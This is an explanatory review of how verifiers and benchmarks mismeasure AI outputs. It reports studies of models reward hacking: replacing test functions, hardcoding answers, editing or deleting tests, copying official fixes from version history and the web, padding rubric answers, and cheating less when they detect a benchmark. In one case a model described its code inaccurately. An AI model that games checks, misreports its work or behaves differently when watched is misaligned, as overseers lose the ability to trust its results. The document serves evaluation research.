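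Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems were hacks, compared with about 0% for models trained without the loophole. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the test function. In some runs, these correct answers became rarer late in training as hacks became more common. That comes close to reward hacking in the strict sense, because the model was losing the ability or the tendency to solve problems while it kept earning rewards.

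The researchers then discarded every hack before it could influence training. The hack rate still reached 0.9%, and the model replaced the test function more and more often, probably because correct answers that also replaced it still earned rewards. Penalizing the hacks kept the rate at about zero.

That loophole was deliberate and easy to use, but Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) found one by accident in their benchmark, *Gaia2*. It gives agents tasks on a simulated phone, and its verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference solution. The verifier checks fields such as email identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent. When they used an early version as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its answers to search tasks with increasingly complex code, which led the language model to pass them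 wrongly. Adding a general check on the style of the answer stopped this in later runs.

On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the final verifier accepted were right, so its top-score failure rate was about 1%. The rate for a language-model judge on its own was 47%. Error rates measured before training, including these two, would not predict what happens when an agent trains against the verifier.

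Both cases show models learning a particular trick, but it is harder to establish that training makes a model try to satisfy the verifier in general. The best evidence in Rogero's review comes from a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers gave o3 beliefs about what users, developers and the grader each preferred, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model favoured the grader, and more strongly as training progressed.

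### Counting hacks

A hidden test can show that a program is wrong, but someone still has to judge whether it is a hack. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector to do this for GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real software run faster. For each patch, the detector gathers the relevant tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a rubric for telling real improvements from gaming. GPT-5 reviews this material several times independently, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

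On average, 30% of attempts were hacks, such as patches that stored the results of earlier calls or deleted features to save time. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts on average, and as many as 30% for o3. GSO also requires a patch to achieve 95% of the expert's speed-up, and many hacks did not meet that condition.

The majority vote can't correct mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand and used the results to tune the detector. This should keep false alarms down, but checking flagged patches doesn't show how many hacks the detector missed.

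Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the visible tests and the script that ran them, both of which the agents could edit. To detect hacks, the researchers held back up to 30% of the tests, watched for changes to the test files, had language models judge the code, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves. They counted hardcoded answers and altered tests as hacks. They classed "heuristic" programs separately, such as one that solved small inputs properly and printed the same guess for all large ones.

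On the 145 problems with clear specifications, their percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

| | Passes visible and hidden tests | Passes visible tests only | Fails visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 263 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |

(The honest attempts include five in which Gemini's agent deleted the test files after passing them. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned, but it did not help the agent pass.)

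The middle column is the failing set. Of its nine programs, two were hacks and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of the five hacks in the bottom row are outside the failing set. Two of those three hardcoded too few answers to pass even the visible tests. In the third, the agent had changed the test script, but its program was correct. The three heuristics in the first column are also a problem, because they passed the hidden tests despite being wrong in general.

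The number of hacks can therefore rise or fall without changing the size of the failing set. The LeetCode researchers avoided part of this problem by requiring a hack to fail the real tests, which puts every hack in the failing set. However, their main count then leaves out the 14% of answers that were correct but also replaced the test function. Developers need the failing set to measure how often users get broken code, but to find out what training has taught the model, they should count every attempted hack, including the ones that failed.

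Detectors also make mistakes, and hacks are often rare enough that false alarms outnumber them. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found hacks in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). METR's automated detector flagged 4.6% of the runs without hacks and missed 16.7% of the hacks. At those rates, about 70% of the flags would be false, so counting flags without human review would greatly overstate the number of hacks.

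Researchers can avoid judging a model's intent by giving it tasks that cannot be solved honestly. NIST describes a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that used unsolvable versions of common benchmarks, so any pass had to be a hack. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Shetty and Jain object that this measures how models respond to contradictory specifications, which may differ from how they behave on realistic tasks. Gabor and colleagues add that some of the "hacks" corrected a faulty test, which a user might well have wanted if the instructions had not forbidden it.

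### Rates for models in 2026

The cheating rates reported in 2026 range from zero to over 60%, and much of that range reflects differences between tests. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tasks and found that all five models it tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on unsolvable coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

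METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This made it difficult to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Because this percentage counts only successful runs, it is closer to a top-score failure rate than most of these figures are.

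The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December from 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring system or overstep its limits. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

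A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of tasks where Opus 5.5 cheated about 30%. On one of the tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are quick and tentative, and most concern a single task, but they suggest that a rate measured in an obvious test could understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

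peralice also nearly dismissed the remaining cases as errors by the grader, because the model's own account of its solutions sounded honest. The code turned out to use different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though each had one company's models as an exception. Rogero also cites *SpecBench*, which found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

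### The reply that these are ordinary errors

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that exploitation explains much of the failing set, because ordinary mistakes also get past weak checks. The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues read contained nothing aimed at the tests, and honest attempts outnumbered hacks four to two in the failing set for EvilGenie's clear problems. The heuristics could count as either exploits or honest attempts, since a programmer with the agents' ten-minute limit might also submit something that handles most inputs.

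Some apparent cheating may also come from misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked models about their actions, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, and AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood what the task permitted. If so, clearer instructions should help, but the evidence is mixed. Rogero reproduces a METR test from 2025 in which a model hacked one task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with an instruction not to cheat, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Mythos Preview's rate on the unsolvable problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0% with an instruction against hacking, though this could be because it follows instructions more closely, not because it had misunderstood the rules.

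The reply is much weaker for outputs that make sense only as ways to pass the check. An ordinary bug does not replace the function that runs the tests, and an agent trying to answer a search question honestly has no reason to fill its answer with code. AISI also found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. In the LeetCode experiment, the comparison with models trained without the loophole rules out ordinary error as the main explanation.

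Exploitation happens, but its share of the failing set varies widely. It made up most of the set in the LeetCode experiment, where one easy trick worked on every problem, and about a fifth on EvilGenie's clear problems. Evaluations of finished models also can't show by themselves that training against a verifier caused the behaviour. That requires comparing the same model before and after training.

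It also matters whether the tests match the specification. Nine of EvilGenie's 14 hacks came from 27 runs on nine problems whose tests contradicted the specification or accepted only one of many valid answers. In one problem, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a valid answer, but the tests accepted only a particular pair that no solver could have deduced. Hardcoding that pair is a hack by the benchmark's definition, but a program that computed a different valid pair would have failed both the visible and the hidden tests.

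## The view that the external test is often the one at fault

A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may contain a bug that the visible tests missed, or it may be correct and the hidden tests wrongly rejected it. The disagreement alone doesn't show which suite is at fault, because external tests can contain mistakes too.

These mistakes matter more as generators improve. Suppose the hidden tests catch every wrong program but also reject 5% of right ones. If 80 of every 100 programs that pass the visible tests are right, the hidden tests reject the 20 wrong programs and 4 right ones, so 17% of the measured failures are right programs. If 98 are right, the same tests reject the 2 wrong programs and about 5 right ones, and the share rises to 71%.

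### Tests that reject right programs

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source Python projects. Engineers screened them for unfair tests in 2024, with three reviewers per task. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only the tasks where faults were most likely. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

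In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imports the function `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

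Faults like these don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires the `edit_only` parameter, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized this from a later version of the software. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass such a test, while one that writes an equally good fix from scratch fails. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be solved without this kind of knowledge, a model could fairly earn at most 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

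### Answer keys and answer checkers

Maths and physics benchmarks usually compare a final answer with a key, so either the key or the comparison can be wrong. Xin (2026) tested the comparison in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must be a mistake, so nobody has to judge whether the rejection was right.

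Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. With the default settings of one library, math-verify, 93% of errors came from spaces and punctuation. The checkers' acceptance rates are not strictly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer its developers say it handles. But on the 15,704 variants that changed only spacing and punctuation, the rejection rates of three of the checkers still ranged from 4.4% to 50.0%.

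Two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. A developer who used one configuration as the internal verifier and the other as the external test could find many disagreements even if every answer were right. That rate doesn't show how far off any published score is, since models don't write all these variants equally often.

One of the four checkers also accepts wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In the tests, it accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or higher.

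In physics benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys were more common than faulty grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit questions from six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they found, 194 were in the question or its reference answer, 95 were in the grading, and only 19 were in the model's physics. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key listed √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

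The corrected scores are harder to interpret than these counts. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the correction. But the number of questions also fell from 202 to 116, so its right answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The auditors checked for flaws only in questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, and they removed the flawed ones. Any flawed questions that it had passed stayed in, so the corrected score is probably too high.

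The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is much stronger evidence. The experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, fixed 29, removed one, and kept the same grading procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Even experts can write a question that has more than one defensible answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas to avoid grading errors, but discovered after the final runs that two prompts had left a convention open. Their answer key allows for each convention the agents used. With only one failure, a single wrong entry in the key would have doubled the measured failure rate.

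### Tests written by language models

Developers increasingly have language models write the tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to write test suites for the 164 problems in HumanEval+, then ran the suites on 1,560 programs known to be correct and 904 known to be incorrect. The suites rejected 58% to 92% of the correct programs, depending on which model wrote the tests.

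The suites also rejected about 94% or more of the wrong programs, so a developer who tried them only on wrong code would think they were excellent. The usual fault was a wrong expected output. In a separate study of suites from one 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but rejected the benchmark's reference solution because the model had miscalculated what the program should return. The models were much better at judging whether a program was right than at writing tests for it.

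Chen and colleagues removed most of the problem by discarding every suite that rejected the reference solution. The remaining suites rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs. Only 5% to 39% of the suites survived, but replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's actual output raised the usable share for the 14-billion-parameter model from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of the wrong programs.

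The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic, because two Qwen models wrote all the programs used to measure it. When the programs came from other model families, the false rejection rate of one Qwen model's surviving suites rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. A suite that accepts the reference solution may therefore still reject other correct programs.

These models wrote their tests without extended reasoning. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on for two stronger models, the share of correct programs that the tests accepted rose from 49% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.8 and fell from 39% to 32% for GPT-5.1, though the fall may be due to chance.

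Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found the same problem when using a language model to strengthen weak test suites in SWE-bench Verified. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix. When Rajan reran eight tests that a judge model had approved, six failed on correct code. One of them was written as if a text-encoding function decoded text.

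### Tests that accept wrong programs

False acceptances have the opposite effect and hide failures, because a program whose bugs the external test misses is left out of the failing set.

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used coding dataset, are wrong. In another dataset, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass are too slow. Slow programs pass because the test inputs are too small to reveal them. In one problem, a program has to find the longest walk that never goes uphill along a row of squares. A program that restarts its search from every square is fast on 20 squares but far too slow on 100,000 squares in descending order of height.

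He and colleagues had a language model write small programs that generate difficult inputs, including worst cases like that one. They took the expected outputs from human-written solutions and kept only those on which at least 90% of the solutions agreed. Among programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the tests, the failure rate was 39% with tests from an older dataset, TACO, and 21% with the new ones. On the hardest problems, the rate fell from 82% to 44%.

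The two sets of tests also gave different results when used as training rewards. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against the TACO tests lowered its accuracy on a separate coding benchmark from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training against the new tests raised it to 39.4%. When the model had ten attempts at each problem, the share it solved rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with the TACO tests and to 64.8% with the new tests.

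SWE-bench Verified accepts some wrong patches as well as rejecting some correct ones. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to write deliberately wrong patches for 49 of its tasks, and for 14 of those tasks at least one patch passed the whole test suite. OpenAI's audit was less likely to find false acceptances because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

After Rajan adjusted for difficulty as rated by human programmers, scores across 134 models and agents submitted to the benchmark were 14.1 points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35. This suggests, but does not show, that wrong patches had raised the scores. The adjustment had already reduced the difference from 25.6 points, so a finer measure of difficulty might reduce it further. All 14 tasks also came from two projects. The reported confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points understates the uncertainty for other tasks, because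 every submission was tested on the same 49.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 to be broken, while five engineers also reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, including tasks whose tests are too strict and tasks whose tests are too weak.

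The best models had passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be good patches that happened to suit a strict test, but others may be incomplete fixes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

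### Scores earned through a shortcut

A benchmark can also give a misleading score because the agent had access to something it shouldn't have. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built HackDetect to find such cases. It uses a language model to examine the record of a run and decide whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether it earned credit as a result. Where a comparison score exists, the method calculates

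$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score earned with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Shao and colleagues give this gap for five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Source of the extra score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | An empty submission received full credit | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring procedure | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback during the task gave away the target | 0.835 |
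| A test of causal discovery | The data listed causes before their effects | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents found the paper containing the solution | 0.447 |

These effects are large, but they come from cases that happened to have a comparison score, so they don't give the average inflation on any benchmark. The Frontier Science figure is also less certain than the causal-discovery one, because it is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper (average 0.850) and the remaining runs (average 0.403), and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

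Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs. They found a misleading score in 67% of the successful runs on Frontier Science and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, but in no more than 22% on any other benchmark. Five sets of runs had no misleading scores. Several of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates are weak evidence about the whole benchmark. On 53 Frontier Science runs that the researchers labelled by hand, HackDetect missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

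An empty submission that receives full credit is a false acceptance. A solution copied from a paper may be correct, like the copied fixes that NIST described, in which case the score is wrong only as a measure of the model's ability. Leaked solutions still make the failing set look smaller than it would be in ordinary use, where most problems have no solution available to copy.

The AI company Poolside came across a leak of this kind during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the company's Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way.

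In each task, the agent received a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed, but the copy's version history still contained later changes. The agent searched the history for a description of the bug, found the official fix and read it. Adams and colleagues removed the later history, but agents then looked for the fix on GitHub, in web archives and in published versions of the software. Telling agents not to copy solutions made this less common but did not stop it.

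Some cases were hard to classify. On a graphics task in another benchmark, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it for ideas without copying it directly. Programmers routinely do this, and Adams and colleagues did not want to count it as cheating.

### When the choice of test reverses a ranking

A test that makes the same errors on every generator's outputs can still rank the generators correctly. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example where the errors differed enough to reverse a ranking. They had image generators draw a set number of objects or parts, such as three chairs or a dresser with six drawers. Humans checked whether each image was usable and had the right count, and so did language models that accept images.

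| Generator | Images that passed the human check |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 92.0% |
| Z-Image | 71.3% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 66.6% |

Z-Image scored 4.74 points higher than FLUX.2-dev in the human check, but 3.1 to 6.4 points lower under all four automatic protocols. The protocols scored Z-Image about right but passed too many images from FLUX.2-dev. In the wider study, FLUX.2-dev's pictures of traffic lights caused much of the disagreement between humans and automatic checkers. Humans rejected most of these pictures as unusable, often because several signals shared one pole, but the automatic checkers still found plausible counts.

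The four protocols all used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with different instructions and examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate models. The human ranking is also uncertain. One annotator labelled all the Z-Image images, and the 95% interval for Z-Image's lead is 1.9 to 7.5 points on these prompts. For a wider range of counting tasks, the interval is −4.4 to 14.1 points, so FLUX.2-dev could be the better generator overall. Both rankings also change when the traffic lights are left out.

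The comparison between Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev supports the same point with more data. Humans put Qwen-Image 25.4 points ahead, and all 20 automatic configurations showed a smaller lead. One configuration gave the two generators almost the same score, even though its average score for the two was within 3 points of the human average. An automatic test can therefore match human judgement on average and still be useless for choosing between two generators.

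### Auditing the test

If a hidden test has rejected a correct program, an engineer can compare the program with the specification and show which requirement the test misstated or added. Many failures remain after such checks. OpenAI's engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the 138 tasks they reviewed. After the repairs to CMT-Benchmark, about 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were still wrong.

Some of the remaining mistakes are clear. In all four attempts at one physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three numbers it had to add (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals instead.

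Which outputs developers audit also affects the result. If they review only the failures, they can find false rejections but never false acceptances, so every correction raises the score. They need to audit a sample of the passes too, preferably with reviewers who don't know the test's verdict. Developers can then use the two error rates to correct the estimated size of the failing set.

Faulty tests are also a poor explanation when the failure rate changes but the tests do not. When Liang and colleagues put the visible tests into the prompt, the share of accepted programs that failed the hidden tests rose from 5.6% to 18.8%. Even if every failure before that change had been a false rejection, the same error rate would account for only 5.6 of the 18.8 percentage points. Anyone who blames the hidden tests for the rest would have to show that they rejected correct programs more often when the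 prompt included the visible tests.

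## Does a stronger verifier close the gap?

If a developer replaces the internal verifier with a more accurate one and changes nothing else, the effect on the gap between V and S depends on what causes it. If the cause is noise, the gap should shrink along with the verifier's errors. If the cause is selection, the gap should shrink only if the new verifier makes fewer large mistakes near the top of its ranking. If the generator learns to exploit the verifier, accuracy matters less than which errors remain, because the generator needs only one that is easy to exploit. If the external test is at fault, the gap should stay, since even a perfect verifier would accept correct outputs that the test fails.

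In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this experiment at the data company Scale AI. The stronger verifier removed most of the exploitation they measured, but the model's answers still got worse in ways that the scoring criteria barely covered.

### One model, two verifiers

The generator, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The verifier, also a language model, marked whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

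Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Within each subject, the training runs differed only in the verifier. The external measure was a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its score and the verifier's came from how each applied the criteria.

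Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the verifier and the panel grade the model's answers to 300 test questions. They then looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. For each criterion, let *N* be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. Let *J* be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let *w* be its weight. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N},$$

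where the sums cover every criterion for all 300 questions. This is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejects. It resembles a top-score failure rate, but it counts criteria instead of whole answers, and it ignores criteria that the verifier was already crediting.

| Subject and verifier | Wrongly credited before training | Wrongly rejected before training | Exploitation rate during training |
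|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21% |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28% |

(The error rates before training are shares of all criteria, with the panel's majority verdict as the standard.)

The exploitation rate showed no upward trend under the strong verifier, but it rose by 26 points in medicine and 12 in science under the weak one. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in medicine, so the problem was not specific to a small generator.

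A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the model was learning more exploits. The model's answers change between checks, so some criteria gain credit by chance and lose it later. Once real improvement slows, these chance gains make up more of the new credits, and a weak verifier gets many of them wrong. The scores are therefore important supporting evidence. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. With the strong verifier, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

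HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, showed the same divergence. The model scored 0.214 before training. With the weak verifier, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. By these scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text says 25%. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

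Both runs used the same external tests, so faulty tests can't explain most of the difference. The zero-average noise of the Variance Inequality is also a poor explanation for the late decline.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer generator, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the verifier, and the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much per token. On a difficult set of HealthBench questions, the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. A bias that grows as the answers change could still cause the scores to diverge in this way.

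### How far to trust the panel

The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 when two graders agree completely.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
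| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels support the ranking of the two verifiers, but they give little reason to prefer the panel to the strong verifier, whose agreement with the experts was almost as high. The panel rejects 15% to 21% of the strong verifier's new credits, and some of those rejections may be mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count. The rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are nearly always right. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models on different rubrics, so their agreement with the panel might have been different on the answers in this study.

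The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and changed little during training.

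This suggests that the strong verifier makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. The result also differs from the LeetCode experiment, where the model found one trick and used it everywhere. The categories are broad, though, and language models assigned them, so a new trick within one category could go unnoticed.

### A warning signal that needs no panel

Having three frontier models grade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the rubrics and the model in training. At each check, they put the rubric into the model's prompt and have it write ten answers per question. They then compute how probable those same answers are with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

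$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}).$$

Δ is normally negative, because an answer is more probable when the prompt contains the rubric it was meant to satisfy. A value of −0.3, for example, means that a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, Δ should move towards zero.

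In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, but the training reward showed no such change. The method depends on the model writing good answers when it can see the rubric, and it did. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel gave those answers 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Showing the untrained model the rubric raised its score far more than hundreds of training steps did, but users' questions don't normally come with a rubric.

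Stopping at the right time helped only a little. In medical runs with the weak verifier and three model sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Δ also can't be used to detect problems that the rubric leaves out, because it measures only how far the model has absorbed that rubric.

### Criteria that leave out what matters

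To see what the rubrics left out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after training in the medical run with the strong verifier. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

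| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they made more claims, including more false ones. These trends are consistent with the model gaining points through coverage, but they don't prove that the rubrics' balance caused the decline.

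A better verifier can correct the mistake of crediting an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet. But even a perfect verifier has no basis for marking down a padded answer if no criterion penalizes padding.

A stronger verifier still helped indirectly. When GPT-5.4 judged overall quality without the rubric, scores in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

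The size of the reversal also depends on the judges' instructions. Under the prompt without the rubric, judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the untrained model's.

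*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal but gives a different explanation. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on more detailed HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In one emergency, the model advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters.

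The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the most important decision by earning easier points elsewhere. When they grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. So how a reward combines its criteria can matter even when their wording stays the same. But two-thirds of the loss remained, and missing criteria may still explain part of it. A more accurate verifier would fix neither problem, because it could mark every criterion correctly and still produce the wrong reward.

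### When the more accurate verifier fails

In the rubric study, the verifier that was more accurate before training was also harder to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the reverse in mathematics. They used a rule-based checker and a small language model that reconsidered the answers the checker rejected. Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate: 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of right answers, up from 49%.

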